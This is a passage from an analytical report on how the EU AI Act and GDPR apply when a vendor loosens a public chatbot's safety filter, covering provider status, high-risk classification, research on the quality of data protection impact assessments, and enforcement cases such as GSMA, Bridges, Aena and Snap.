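For a system that is not high-risk, switching off a filter does not change what the system is for, so Article 25 does not make the customer the provider of a high-risk system. For the rent support assistant, whether the customer becomes the provider depends on whether switching off the filter is a substantial modification.

A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment, the check a high-risk system must pass before anyone can market or use it. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the Act's technical requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. If the vendor assessed the assistant with the filter both on and off, and the instructions allow either setting, a city that turns the filter off is using the product as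 intended.

Suppose instead that the instructions require the jailbreak filter to stay on, because the vendor relied on it to meet the requirement in Article 15 that high-risk systems resist attacks. A city that turned it off would breach Article 26 by ignoring the instructions. The city would probably also become the provider, since the vendor had not planned for this change and the change weakens compliance.

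The hardest case is when the instructions don't mention the filter but the settings menu has a switch to turn it off. The switch suggests that somebody foresaw its use. But if the assistant runs on another company's model, the menu may come from that company, and the assistant's provider may never have assessed what happens when the filter is off. The city should ask the provider for a written answer on whether it has done so before turning the filter off.

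Becoming a provider would be a heavy burden for a city, which would need its own quality management system, technical documentation and conformity assessment. The original provider would have to cooperate, which under the amendments can include supplying technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider is exempt from this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. That exception seems to cover ordinary products that a customer puts to a high-risk use, but not an assistant that was high-risk from the start.

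When the vendor itself turns off the filter, the city does not become a provider, because it has not modified anything. But if the city launched the assistant under its own name on a hosted model, it is already the provider and has to judge whether the model vendor's change amounts to a substantial modification of the city's system. If it does, Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment.

Separate guidelines on Article 25 are in preparation, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that the Commission released this draft on 19 May. The draft is not binding, and the final version may differ.

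### Whether a vendor's change ends the exemption for older systems

Article 111 exempts high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before the high-risk rules apply. The cut-off for Annex III systems is now 2 December 2027, though the Commission's draft guidelines still give the old date, 2 August 2026. The exemption ends if the system undergoes "significant changes" in its design on or after the cut-off. A vendor could therefore loosen a filter in November 2027 without ending the exemption, but the same change a month later might end it.

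The Act does not define a significant change. Recital 177 of the original text (recitals explain a law's articles) treats it as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. That helps only partly, because the definition of a substantial modification refers to the initial conformity assessment, which an older system may never have had. The recital on this point in the European Union's 2026 amendments is unclear, because it first describes the exemption as lasting while the design "remains unchanged", and then says that a significant change ends it.

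A small adjustment to a filter's threshold would probably not be significant under either text. Replacing the model behind the assistant probably would be, if the new model assessed applicants differently. Whether removing a whole filter is significant is less clear, and should depend on how much the system relied on that filter to protect people. A vendor that replaces its model every few months is unlikely to keep the exemption for long.

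The article covers operators, a term that includes both providers and deployers. A vendor's redesign could therefore trigger the city's duties under Article 26, and probably Article 27, even if the city itself did nothing. The city should ask the vendor whether it considers each major update a significant change, and keep a record of the answer.

Public authorities gain less from the exemption than companies do. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, so the city gains at most two years and eight months. A private employer with an old recruitment tool could stay exempt indefinitely if nobody significantly changed the tool's design. That gives the vendor a reason to leave an outdated filter alone, because any major change to it, even an improvement, could end the exemption.

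### When a benefits chatbot becomes high-risk

Annex III includes AI used by or for public authorities to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits and services (McCann FitzGerald, *Essential Services Spotlight*). Small extensions to what the city's chatbot does could bring it into this category. The classifications below are inferences from the Act and the Commission's draft.

| What the city intends the chatbot to do | Likely classification |
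|---|---|
| Explain the rules for rent support to anyone who asks | Not high-risk, because it evaluates nobody |
| File applicants' documents by type | Probably exempt, as a narrow procedural task |
| Ask for a resident's income and rent, then tell them whether they qualify | Probably high-risk |
| Assess an application and recommend a decision to a caseworker | High-risk |

The third row is the most debatable because the city could argue that the chatbot only gives advice and a caseworker makes the real decision after the resident applies. The European Commission's draft gives this argument little support. Under the draft, the intended purpose is decisive and human involvement cannot change it, so having a caseworker make the final decision would not take the chatbot off the list.

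Article 6 exempts systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only carry out a narrow procedural task or prepare for a human assessment. This exemption could be narrower than many providers expect, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). A system that profiles people never qualifies. Profiling includes the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone's economic situation, which is close to what a chatbot does when it compares a resident's income with the limit for rent support. The city also can't avoid the rules by using one program to collect the figures and another to compare them, because under the draft, programs that together materially influence an individual decision count as one system.

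A safeguard change can push a chatbot in this direction. Suppose the city instructs its chatbot to explain the rules but never to tell residents whether they qualify. The vendor then replaces the model, and the new one follows that instruction less closely and starts telling residents whether they qualify. This does not automatically make the chatbot high-risk, because its classification depends on the purpose the provider intends, and the city still intends it to give only general information.

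That defence gets weaker once the city knows the chatbot is giving verdicts. If staff began to direct applicants to it for a first assessment, they would have changed its purpose, and the city would have a high-risk provider's duties under Article 25. The city can check whether the new model still follows the instruction by testing it with a few prompts such as "Do I qualify?"

The same problem can arise with a general assistant such as Microsoft Copilot. If a caseworker pastes applications into one and asks who qualifies, the user has chosen the purpose, and DLA Piper (2026) warns that the user may then take on a provider's duties. But the European Commission's draft guidelines also put responsibility on a vendor that presents its assistant as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Under the draft, those uses count as intended and the assistant counts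 as high-risk. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them. If the final guidelines keep this position, vendors will probably write clearer exclusions, and a city that ignored them would find it harder to argue that the vendor had intended its use.

### Chatbots outside the high-risk rules

Most general chatbots and assistants are not high-risk in ordinary use. Articles 26 and 27 therefore do not apply to the chatbot that only explains benefits, however much the vendor changes its filter. The literacy and transparency duties still apply, but any duty to assess the filter change would come from the GDPR or national law.

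The main argument for this limit is proportionality. The European Commission describes the Annex III list as targeted, so that most systems in the eight areas avoid unnecessary burdens. Organisations use chatbots to answer questions about opening hours, suggest recipes and take meeting notes. If they had to log and formally oversee every one, they would have less time for the few systems that make decisions about people's lives. With a closed list, organisations can also tell before launch whether the rules apply. Authorities and standards bodies were not ready in 2026 even for the systems already on the list, so a longer list would have made the delays worse.

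A chatbot's purpose is a poor guide to how much harm a weaker safeguard can do. A woman who asks about emergency housing faces the same danger whether the chatbot evaluates her application or only explains the rules. Wrong general advice can be harder to correct than a wrong decision. If a caseworker using AI rejects her application, she can usually challenge the decision, but if a chatbot wrongly tells her that people in her position do not qualify, she may never apply and so have no decision to appeal. The Act requires logs, human oversight and a fundamental rights impact assessment for the caseworker's tool, but none of these for a chatbot that only explains the rules.

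Only providers of high-risk systems have to supply the Article 13 instructions, which include accuracy figures and planned changes, so a city with an ordinary chatbot has to rely on the vendor's release notes and its own tests.

The case for the limit is convincing for conformity assessments, which would be excessive for most chatbots. The case is much weaker for monitoring, keeping some records and stopping a system that has become dangerous. These measures are a small burden compared with the harm they can prevent, and a public body that takes its GDPR duties seriously will already be doing much of this.

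The Commission could narrow the gap without a new law. Article 7 lets it add uses to Annex III within the eight existing areas if they are at least as risky as those already listed. The criteria include how far people depend on the outcome, whether their economic circumstances make them vulnerable, and how hard the harm is to reverse. A public authority's advice on benefits would score highly on all three. In the meantime, a city can voluntarily apply Article 26's monitoring and suspension rules to its chatbot, and write down in advance which test results would make it switch the chatbot off.

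## What research shows about the quality of impact assessments

Reopening a DPIA after a filter change helps little if the DPIA was poor. Quality can mean three things. A DPIA is legally complete if it contains everything the law requires, including the GDPR's four minimum elements (a description of the processing, its necessity and proportionality, its risks, and the measures to address them). Its reasoning is sound if its conclusions follow from evidence about the system the organisation actually uses. It has an effect if it changes what the organisation does.

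The city's DPIA could succeed in one sense and fail in the others. It might contain all four elements but rate the risk of abuse as low only because the vendor praises its own filter. It might be carefully reasoned from test results but be filed away without anyone acting on it, so the filter stays off. A caseworker's half-page email might be worthless as a DPIA but still persuade the IT department to switch the filter back on.

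Researchers know most about whether impact assessments are complete and well reasoned, because a reader can check much of this in the document, and far less about their effect. None of the studies below examined changes to AI safeguards, so applying their findings to the city's filter is an inference.

### What the EDPS found in 79 DPIAs

The most useful count of faults in finished data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) comes from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. These institutions have their own data protection regulation, but its rules on DPIAs closely match the GDPR's. For its 2024 survey, the EDPS asked 72 institutions for their two latest DPIAs, or their ten latest in the case of the Commission, the Parliament and the Council's secretariat. It received 79 out of a possible 168. *EDPS DPIA Survey 2024* (García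 Sánchez, 2024) presents the results, which measure the DPIAs' completeness and, less precisely, their reasoning.

| What the EDPS looked for | DPIAs out of 79 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to assess the risks to people's rights and freedoms properly | 37 | 47% |
| Lacked minimum content | 15 | 19% |
| Documented some input from the data protection officer | 45 | 57% |
| Documented the officer's advice on whether to consult the EDPS | 26 | 33% |
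| Documented consultation of representatives of the people affected | 3 | 4% |

The most common gap in the 15 incomplete DPIAs was proportionality. The institutions explained why they needed the data but not whether the benefit justified the intrusion. The city could make the same mistake after a filter change. It could easily show that it needs records of conversations to test the new filter, but never ask whether a better test justifies keeping a year of residents' questions about debt and illness.

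The count of 15 incomplete DPIAs is probably too low. The law requires a DPIA to assess the risks to people's rights, so on a strict reading at least 37 of the 79 were incomplete.

The figures on consultation include only what institutions wrote down. Some may have consulted their data protection officer or the people affected without recording it. A record also doesn't prove that an institution acted on what it heard, because some ignored or overruled their officer's advice.

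The EDPS asked only for DPIAs after which the institution had decided not to consult it, so the sample leaves out those that led to a consultation. Institutions must consult the EDPS if a high risk remains, so in the sampled cases they considered the remaining risk acceptable. Several said they had never consulted the EDPS because their measures always reduced the risk enough. That is hard to believe, because nearly half the DPIAs hadn't properly assessed the risks to people's rights. An institution that rates its risks too low also avoids review by the EDPS.

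DPIAs that did lead to a consultation may have been better, so 47% is not a reliable estimate for all DPIAs. It is even less reliable for cities and companies, whose DPIAs outsiders rarely see. García Sánchez also called the conclusions preliminary.

### Scores, security and copied text

The EDPS did not count most faults in reasoning, but it described several that matter when a vendor changes a filter. Many institutions scored each risk numerically, and many of their DPIAs didn't explain the scores. Suppose the city's DPIA rates the likelihood of abuse reaching a teenager as 2 out of 5. If nobody recorded that the 2 assumed a filter set to "Block some", nobody can tell whether the score still holds once the vendor loosens that filter, and staff would probably leave it unchanged.

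Institutions also relied too much on information security, and some of their templates had hardly any room for other risks. A security team asks whether an outsider could steal, alter or delete data, and the answers might be the same after the vendor loosens the city's filter. Such an assessment would leave out the woman whose question about emergency housing now gets an answer and the teenager who now reads something abusive.

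A system can harm people even when it works as intended and nobody hacks it. In an earlier survey, the EDPS (2020) read DPIAs on security cameras at institutions whose buildings stood on likely routes for political demonstrations. Almost none mentioned that the cameras might discourage people from protesting.

Some of the 2024 DPIAs identified a risk but did not address it. Others did not follow up on a risk that the institution had already found in its threshold assessment, the short check of whether it needs a DPIA. One referred to "possible measures" without naming any. A DPIA for a filter change would have the same flaw if it promised only "appropriate content filtering", because that statement could still be true after the vendor removed half its filters.

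García Sánchez advises controllers not to just copy their service providers' documentation, but doesn't say how many had done so. A vendor describes its AI product for all its customers, so its text can't show the city how the filter treats residents who write in a minority language, though copying it is tempting because the vendor knows the filter best. Copied text also goes out of date when the vendor replaces the filter, and nothing in it shows the change.

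### Four years of progress, mostly in numbers

The 2020 survey drew on 40 replies and 17 completed data protection impact assessments (DPIAs). Only 4 of 39 institutions had completed more than two. Between 2018 and late 2024, institutions carried out 242 DPIAs, but 41 institutions had done one or none.

Whether the DPIAs got better is much less clear. In 2020 the EDPS already complained that institutions looked at risk from their own point of view. One data protection officer told it that colleagues saw data processing as "something ethereal" with no direct effect on anyone's life. The 2024 review found the same weakness, but there is no earlier rate to compare with the 47%, because in 2020 the EDPS considered 17 very different DPIAs too few for firm conclusions.

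The EDPS regarded page count as a weak indicator of a DPIA's quality, partly because some institutions wrote full text and others filled in spreadsheets in tiny print. The 2020 DPIAs ran from five to 55 pages, averaging a little over 16. The EDPS did think five pages too short for a meaningful assessment.

Format seems to matter more. In 2024, the best DPIAs came from checklists with written instructions, examples and counterexamples, especially where the controller had to give a reason for each tick. By contrast, in a threshold assessment from 2020, an institution collecting information on Covid symptoms among its employees and their households answered "NO" to the question about vulnerable people without giving a reason, though some of those households presumably included children. If the city uses a form to screen vendor notices, it should therefore include a line for the reason beside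 the "does not affect residents" box.

Hiring outsiders was no substitute. All the best practices in the 2024 review came from DPIAs that institutions had done themselves.

### How organisations carry out assessments

It is hard to tell from a finished assessment who wrote it, when, or whether anyone used it. Two studies from early 2025 asked practitioners about this. For *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments*, Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra (2026) interviewed 26 privacy professionals in 17 countries, 19 of them in Europe, for 60 to 90 minutes each. For *Illuminating the DPIA Blackbox*, Hansen, Runge and colleagues (2026) analysed 29 responses to an anonymous questionnaire. The largest group of respondents were data protection officers, and 62% worked in organisations with at least 1,000 employees.

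Both studies measure how people say they work, so they are only indirect evidence of whether assessments are sound or have an effect. Both teams recruited through professional networks, which probably reached people who take DPIAs more seriously than most. The two samples may also overlap, since each team included researchers from Karlstad University in Sweden. With 29 responses, a figure near 50% would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points even if the sample had been random. Wairimu and colleagues do not claim that their findings generalise.

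Fourteen of the 26 interviewees had developed their own methods. In the survey, 90% used text templates, 55% described their tools as self-developed, and only two respondents used DPIA software. Wairimu and colleagues found that professionals often adapt methods deliberately to suit an organisation, so a self-developed method isn't necessarily a bad one, but it does make assessments harder to compare. If the city's contractor used one risk scale before the filter change and a consultant used another afterwards, a rise from "low" to "medium" might come from the change of scale rather than a change in risk.

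Twelve interviewees had no explicit criterion for deciding when a DPIA was good enough. When Hansen and colleagues asked respondents to rate their own results, 24% chose "very good", 34% "good" and 38% "acceptable", and only one person chose "poor". The EDPS reviewed different organisations, so the contrast with its findings doesn't prove that these respondents were overconfident, but ratings made without explicit criteria are weak evidence of quality.

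**Timing.** Five interviewees said that organisations mostly do the assessment as an afterthought, when the project is harder to change. Wairimu and colleagues conclude that a late assessment may merely document decisions already taken. After a vendor's update, the city can still raise the filter level, add its own filter or take the chatbot offline. Whoever makes those choices needs the assessment before residents have used the new version for months.

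Eleven interviewees said they rarely or never involved the people whose data they were assessing, while five said they did involve them. Reasons for leaving them out included cost, confidentiality and clients who saw no point in it. Six interviewees treated an employee council as the people affected, which makes sense for staff software but not for a public chatbot. In the survey, 17% had a representative of the people affected on the team. The GDPR requires controllers to seek these people's views only "where appropriate", so leaving them out isn't always unlawful.

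Failing to consult people who work with those affected would be a serious omission when assessing a filter change. The city's prompt tests can show that the new filter blocks a question about a violent partner, but not what the woman who asked it does next. The city could probably find that out by calling a local women's shelter.

Almost half the respondents carried out assessments in teams of two to four people. Data protection officers, IT experts and specialists in the use being assessed were each on more than four-fifths of the teams. Some interviewees said that one employee does nearly everything, or that a lawyer without technical knowledge carries out the assessment. Such a lawyer might accept a vendor's release note describing "improved content filtering" without asking what the filter no longer blocks.

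In the survey, 86% of respondents asked vendors that process data for them for information, and 69% asked for a list of risks and measures. Far fewer worked closely with these vendors. Only 14% had one on the assessment team, and 38% involved third parties in describing the processing, although 79% named the complexity of data processing among their biggest challenges.

Interviewees disagreed about the assessments that vendors write. One said that large vendors' documents save customers a lot of time, and another had received both thorough and unacceptable ones. A third, a privacy consultant in the US, thought they were often intentionally vague. If an assessment is vague, intentionally or not, the city can't tell whether an update has changed something the vendor never specified.

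**Follow-through.** Some interviewees later checked whether the organisation had carried out the measures in the DPIA, but others had little or no way of finding out. One said a completed DPIA is set aside and eventually forgotten. If that happened in the city, the old filter setting for the minority language might stay in place even though the DPIA recommended a stricter one, and the next assessor might assume somebody had changed it.

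### Revision, FRIAs and fatigue

Hansen and colleagues asked when organisations review their DPIAs, and respondents could give several answers.

| When organisations review a DPIA | Share of 29 respondents |
|---|---|
| After a change to the process | 59% |
| At least once a year | 55% |
| After a change to the information system | 52% |
| After a security breach | 24% |
| On a schedule of less than once a year | 17% |
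| Never | 7% |

A new filter is most obviously a change to the information system, but nearly half the respondents didn't select such changes as a trigger. Some of them might still assess a new filter as a change to the process or in a yearly review, though residents could have used it for months before that review.

Hansen and colleagues suggest that, on a strict reading of the GDPR, the 41% who don't review their impact assessments after a change to the process are breaking the law. This goes too far, because the duty to review applies when the risk changes, and some process changes don't affect risk. Their broader point that organisations need a clearer idea of which changes require a review is more convincing.

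The interviews suggest why organisations neglect revision. Most interviewees who gave a schedule favoured one review a year, but six said that organisations don't review DPIAs after completing them. A consultant who recommended a review every four or five months found it hard to persuade clients, who believed they had finished. A Canadian lawyer said revision was "not strictly a legal obligation", though in the EU it is one whenever the risk changes.

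Research so far offers little evidence about the quality of fundamental rights impact assessments (FRIAs). Five of the 26 interviewees had carried out a FRIA, and 16 had not or didn't know what one was. These numbers are unsurprising because the duty doesn't start until December 2027. Interviewees complained about the lack of guidance and of an accepted method. The European Commission has since drafted a questionnaire to help deployers and opened it for comment (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*).

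An interviewee also pointed out that the deployer has to carry out the FRIA, but a more powerful provider controls the system and may not fix the problems the deployer finds. A template won't solve this. For example, a city could document precisely how a new filter fails its minority-language applicants and still be unable to get the old one back.

One interviewee used the term "assessment fatigue" for the burden of doing a FRIA on top of other work. Others worried about paperwork, complexity and cost, though one welcomed additional assessments because IT staff were so reluctant to do the right thing. Half of the 16 interviewees who discussed FRIAs in detail talked about combining them with DPIAs. Vendor updates would make the fatigue worse, since each update could require revising both assessments. The city could run one set of tests for both, as long as someone still checks the rights that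 a DPIA might cover only briefly, such as equal access to benefits.

### What the EDPB's template would improve

The EDPB's draft DPIA template addresses many of these faults. The table matches some of the template's fields to the faults they might correct. The last column is an inference about filter changes, which the template doesn't mention.

| Fault | What the template has a field for | What the city should add after a filter change |
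|---|---|---|
| Outdated descriptions | Version logs for the processing and the DPIA | The vendor's model and filter versions |
| Measures that exist only on paper | The implementation status of each safeguard | Test results for the current version |
| Attention only to security failures | Harms when the system works as designed, and separately when something goes wrong | Missed abuse and over-blocking, by language |
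| Unexplained scores | The method and the meaning of each level | The measured rates behind each rating |
| Ignored advice | The data protection officer's advice and what the controller did about it | The officer's view of the update |
| Nobody consulted | The views of those affected, or the reason for not seeking them | What residents have reported since the update |
| Late assessment | The planned launch date and the date of approval | The dates of the vendor's notice and of the change |

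The field for implementation status may be the most useful of these. The EDPB distinguishes planned, partially implemented and implemented safeguards, and counts a safeguard as implemented only if it operates in the live system and there is evidence that it works as intended. A screenshot of the settings page would not be enough, because customers whose Copilot policy failed to protect confidential emails in early 2026 could have produced one showing that the policy was on. Under this definition, the city should stop calling a filter "implemented" when the vendor replaces it, and restore the label only after testing the new one.

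Separating harms by cause also helps the city decide what to do. If a bug lets threats through in the minority language, the harm belongs under failures, and the city should report the bug and press for a fix. If the same threats get through because the vendor has made the filter block less, as it announced, the system is working as designed, so waiting for a fix would be pointless. The city would have to change its own settings or accept the risk openly.

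The template's term "inherent risk" can be misleading. Risk managers often use it for the risk before any safeguards, but the EDPB uses it for the risk with all the initially planned measures in place. The EDPB's "residual risk" is what remains after the controller adds more measures. If the city planned from the start to rely on the vendor's filter, even the inherent risk rating would assume that the filter works. The DPIA might therefore not include a rating for the risk without the filter, which the city needs when the vendor removes it. Adding a line to each risk with the rating when the filter is off would solve this.

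A template can't ensure that people fill it in well. One interviewee told Wairimu and colleagues that a good template can make sure the required information is there, but not that it is right. For example, someone could complete every field of the EDPB's template with text copied from a vendor's brochure.

The EDPB's template for data protection impact assessments doesn't appear to be final. The EDPB (2026) took comments until 9 June and planned to finalise it afterwards. National authorities would then start adopting it, either as their only template or as a model that their own must be compatible with. In September, the consultation page (*Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment*) still described these steps as yet to come, and the EDPB's news report on its November meeting doesn't mention the template. The sections most relevant to AI could still change, because CEDPO (2026), a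 confederation of data protection officers' associations, asked for improvements on AI and risk assessment.

Organisations don't have to use the EDPB's draft template for data protection impact assessments (DPIAs), according to its *Enhancing compliance and consistency*, though the EDPB encouraged them to do so during the consultation. Use could become compulsory under proposed EU legislation, which would have the European Commission adopt a common template and method, but the law firm Matheson's briefing *EDPB adopts common DPIA template* describes the proposal's survival as uncertain. A city that starts using the draft now should keep its test results in a separate file so that it can easily move them to the final version.

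### Whether better assessments reduce harm

The studies described here do not show whether better DPIAs reduce harm. None counted injuries, wrongful refusals or leaked addresses before and after an assessment. The EDPS graded documents, and the other two studies relied on what practitioners said about their work. Wairimu and colleagues, two of whom worked on a 2024 review of earlier research by Iwaya and colleagues, report that the review found varied practices and limited empirical evidence that assessments work. They add that robust evidence of tangible benefits remains scarce.

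When asked about the benefits of conducting a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), 24 of the 26 interviewees described some, mostly for the organisation, such as compliance and a better overview of its own activities. Fifteen mentioned benefits for the people affected, but often as something a DPIA should achieve. A well-written DPIA may mainly indicate a careful organisation that would have protected people just as well without one.

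The lack of evidence doesn't show that DPIAs fail, partly because their effect is hard to measure. Organisations have to do them for their riskiest uses of data, so a simple comparison might find more harm where there was a DPIA, even if the DPIA had reduced it. A vendor's update would allow a fairer test. Suppose 60 cities use the same chatbot and the vendor loosens the filter for all of them on the same day. Researchers could choose 30 at random to receive help with a thorough review, while the other 30 followed their usual procedures. Two months later, they could run the same prompts through all 60 chatbots and compare how much abuse the filters let through and how many harmless questions they blocked.

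One city can't run that experiment, but it can check whether its reviews have any effect. Staff could record what changed after each review, such as a filter setting, the chatbot's instructions or the phone number it gives to people in danger. They could also switch off the filter in a test copy of the chatbot, present it to reviewers as the vendor's new version, and see whether the reviewers notice, since a review process that misses this is unlikely to catch a subtler change.

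The objection is strongest against polishing the document. There is no evidence that a 55-page DPIA protects residents better than a 15-page one. The case for testing the filter and giving someone the power to act on the results is better, because the city can't act if it doesn't know the filter has stopped catching threats. The city still has to write a complete DPIA, because the law requires one and regulators have fined organisations over inadequate ones. But if it has 40 hours for a review, it should keep the document short and spend most of the time testing the chatbot, talking to the people who use it and making sure the agreed changes happen.

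## What regulators and courts have found inadequate

Regulators and courts seldom rule on the quality of a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). In 2025 Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, signed eleven decisions with fines above €1 million that later became final. Only one was for breaching Article 35 of the GDPR, which requires DPIAs, according to the agency's annual report, *Memoria 2025*. That fine, €10,043,002 for the airport operator Aena, was about a fifth of the total fines the agency imposed that year.

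None of the five cases below concerns a vendor that changed a filter, so applying them to the city's chatbot is an inference.

| Case | Whose technology | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| South Wales Police, face recognition | Another company's product | Court of Appeal ruled the use unlawful in 2020 |
| Mobile World Congress 2021, face recognition | Another company's product | €200,000 fine, which the AEPD upheld on appeal |
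| Snap's My AI chatbot | Snap's own service, built on OpenAI's model | Provisional faults, then a revised DPIA that the regulator accepted |
| Aena, face recognition at airports | Aena's own programme, with outside technology partners | €10,043,002 fine and a suspension, which Aena said it would challenge in court |
| Mobile World Congress 2023, identity documents | The organiser's own app | €50,000 fine for collecting too much data |

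In all five, the authority acted against the organisation that ran the service and not against its suppliers.

### A DPIA that assessed nothing

The GSMA, the mobile phone industry's association, runs the Mobile World Congress, a trade fair in Barcelona. To attend the 2021 fair in person, people had to upload a passport or identity card to the GSMA's website. They could then have staff check their photo at the entrance or agree to face recognition. For those who agreed, software from ScanVis, a supplier outside the EU, turned their photo into a biometric template and matched it against images from the cameras at the doors. By the GSMA's count, 7,585 of 17,462 registered attendees used face recognition.

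The GSMA had a DPIA, dated 17 December 2019. The AEPD's *Resolución de recurso de reposición*, the decision on the GSMA's appeal, describes a form with nine sections of yes-or-no questions and a score of zero for every kind of risk. In several places, the relevant article of the GDPR had been copied out and answered "Yes". The section on necessity noted that the police wanted identity checks and that manual checks were slow, but not why the fair needed face recognition. Under proportionality, the only explanation was that meeting the requirements made biometric templates necessary.

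The AEPD fined the GSMA €200,000 in February 2023. It treated the GSMA's DPIA as nonexistent because it lacked essential elements and so served no purpose. The GSMA appealed to the agency for a lower fine, arguing that far fewer people had used face recognition than the 20,000 attendees mentioned in the decision. The AEPD refused, replying that more than 40% of attendees had used the system and that they had to use it each time they entered. The GSMA also pointed out publicly that there had been no data breach and that face recognition was optional, but a controller can violate Article 35 even if no data is leaked.

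The form was also out of date. It described the process planned for the 2020 fair and mentioned no event from 2021. In 2019 attendees could show paper copies of their documents at the entrance. The GSMA removed that option for 2021, with a few exceptions, because of Covid, but kept the assessment written before the change. The AEPD recorded these dates but imposed the fine because of what the form left out, so the case doesn't establish that an old DPIA is invalid. If the city had assessed its filter properly in 2024, it would be in a much stronger position than the GSMA, though it would still need to show that it had checked whether the assessment held for the current version.

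### Assuming the conclusion and trusting the vendor

South Wales Police piloted a system that scanned people's faces in public places and compared them with a watchlist, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes. Edward Bridges challenged the pilot with the support of the pressure group Liberty. He lost in the High Court in 2019, where the force's DPIA "just about passed muster", according to *Key points from the Bridges facial recognition appeal*, a post on the legal blog Panopticon. He won on three of his five grounds in the Court of Appeal, including one concerning the DPIA, in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020).

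The police had written the DPIA on the basis that the pilot did not infringe people's right to privacy. The judges held that it did, because the rules left officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The DPIA had therefore not properly assessed the risks to people's rights or set out measures to deal with the gaps in the rules. GDPR.Report (2020) noted that the judges still considered the use of the technology proportionate, since the benefits outweighed the interference.

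Two courts thus disagreed about whether the same DPIA was adequate, so it is hard to predict with confidence how a court would judge one. They disagreed mostly because they started from different legal premises. The law firm Gowling WLG (2020) therefore advised organisations planning to use face recognition to assume in their DPIA that the technology engages the right to privacy and probably infringes it.

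A DPIA that starts by assuming the vendor's filter blocks abuse has the same weakness, because every later rating depends on that assumption. This is another reason to rate each risk first with the filter off, then lower the rating only as far as the city's own test results justify.

Bridges also won because the Court of Appeal found that the police had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether their vendor's software was biased by race or sex. The court did not find that the software was in fact biased. An employee of the vendor had given evidence that the faces used to train it were balanced by sex and varied in ethnicity, but the company would not release the details for others to test because they were commercially confidential. The judges thought this might be understandable, but held that it did not allow a public authority to fulfil a duty that it could not delegate.

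This part of the judgment rests on the equality duty that British law places on public bodies, so it does not bind a city in the EU. It is also not a ruling about DPIAs, but its reasoning closely fits the city's position. If the vendor announced that its new filter "performs equally well across languages" but declined to publish the figures, a city relying on that claim would have no evidence about its own residents, even if the claim were true. In the city's invented test, 100 prompts were enough to show that the new filter missed 30% of harmful prompts in the minority language. A court would probably see a test of that size as a reasonable step, since it needs no access to the vendor's training data.

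### No real test of necessity

Aena began testing face recognition in 2019 at the airports of Menorca, Madrid and Barcelona. Its partners included the technology companies Atos and Idemia, and over 62,000 passengers registered, according to Biometric Update's *Spanish airport operator Aena fined $11M over biometric boarding program*. The AEPD's *Resolución sobre solicitud de acceso a la información pública*, a reply to a request for the case file, mentions the use of face recognition at security checks, boarding and self-service bag drops. The non-profit Fundación Éticas and an anonymous individual complained to the AEPD. Aena suspended the programme in June 2024, and the AEPD fined it in November 2025.

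Unlike the GSMA, Aena had produced substantial assessments and consulted the regulator. The Spanish Eye (2025) reports that Aena approached the AEPD twice during the pilots but did not correct the shortcomings the agency identified. The main fault was that Aena had not shown why it needed biometric data when passengers could use less intrusive methods, namely QR codes, digital boarding passes or scanned documents. The AEPD was also concerned that Aena stored the biometric templates centrally, which increased the harm a leak could do and left passengers with less control over their data.

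Aena (2025) disputes the finding. It says that it carried out the DPIAs before each programme started, that passengers gave informed consent, and that no data leaked. It called the breach formal and the fine disproportionate, and said it would go to court. In March 2026 the agency published its fines above €1 million in Spain's official gazette (AEPD, *Resolución de 4 de marzo de 2026*, 2026). It publishes these fines once they are final and enforceable, but "final" here probably means that Aena has no further appeal within the agency, so a court could still annul the fine. Aena may not restart the system until it completes a valid DPIA (Majorca Daily Bulletin, *Data Protection Agency fines Spain airport authority €10 million*, 2025).

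PPC Land, a marketing news site, gives a more detailed account, but it needs some caution because it puts the fine at €1.8 million and attributes it to other articles of the GDPR. According to PPC Land, the AEPD had suggested contactless identity cards as an alternative. Aena replied that these would identify passengers equally well but would not speed up passenger flow as much. Aena also argued that each pilot and the later launch at eight airports were separate operations, but the agency treated them as one because they had the same purpose and worked in much the same way.

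PPC Land also reports that Aena's assessments had no proper review procedure and did not specify how often to revise the DPIA, how to detect a change, or who was responsible. If the report is right, the AEPD criticised a DPIA for lacking review triggers, which makes this the finding most relevant to safeguard changes. But it was one fault among many, and nothing suggests that the agency would have fined Aena for it alone.

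The GSMA's second fine also concerned necessity. At the 2023 congress, which nearly 100,000 people attended, visitors had to upload photos of their identity cards to the GSMA's app. The GSMA said it needed the photos for security, but the AEPD found that less intrusive methods were available and fined it €50,000 in July 2026, according to MLex's *GSMA fined €50,000 in Spain for over-collecting data of trade fair visitors* (2026). The fine was for collecting too much data, so it isn't a ruling on a DPIA, but a DPIA for such an app should compare it with other ways of checking identity.

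These cases matter little for most filter changes. When the vendor loosens the filter, the city still collects the same questions for the same reason, so its earlier assessment of necessity usually still holds. It may not hold if the update adds monitoring, longer storage or an identity check. If the vendor offered to protect teenagers by asking every resident to upload an identity card, the city would have to compare this with asking for a year of birth, or with giving everyone answers suitable for a 14-year-old. After the Aena decision, the city could not justify the upload just by writing that it is more efficient.

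### Assessing after launch, and a warning that disappeared

Of the five cases, Snap's is the most similar to the city's. Snap, which runs the messaging app Snapchat, built a chatbot called My AI on OpenAI's model. It wrote the chatbot's instructions and sent OpenAI each question with some earlier messages and the user's age group and approximate location. It also checked OpenAI's answers against a list of terms and replaced any that matched with an error message. The *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, describes this arrangement and treats Snap as the only controller and OpenAI as a processor.

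| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 February 2023 | Snap completes its first DPIA |
| 27 February 2023 | My AI opens to paying subscribers |
| 13 April 2023 | Second DPIA |
| 19 April 2023 | My AI opens to all UK users |
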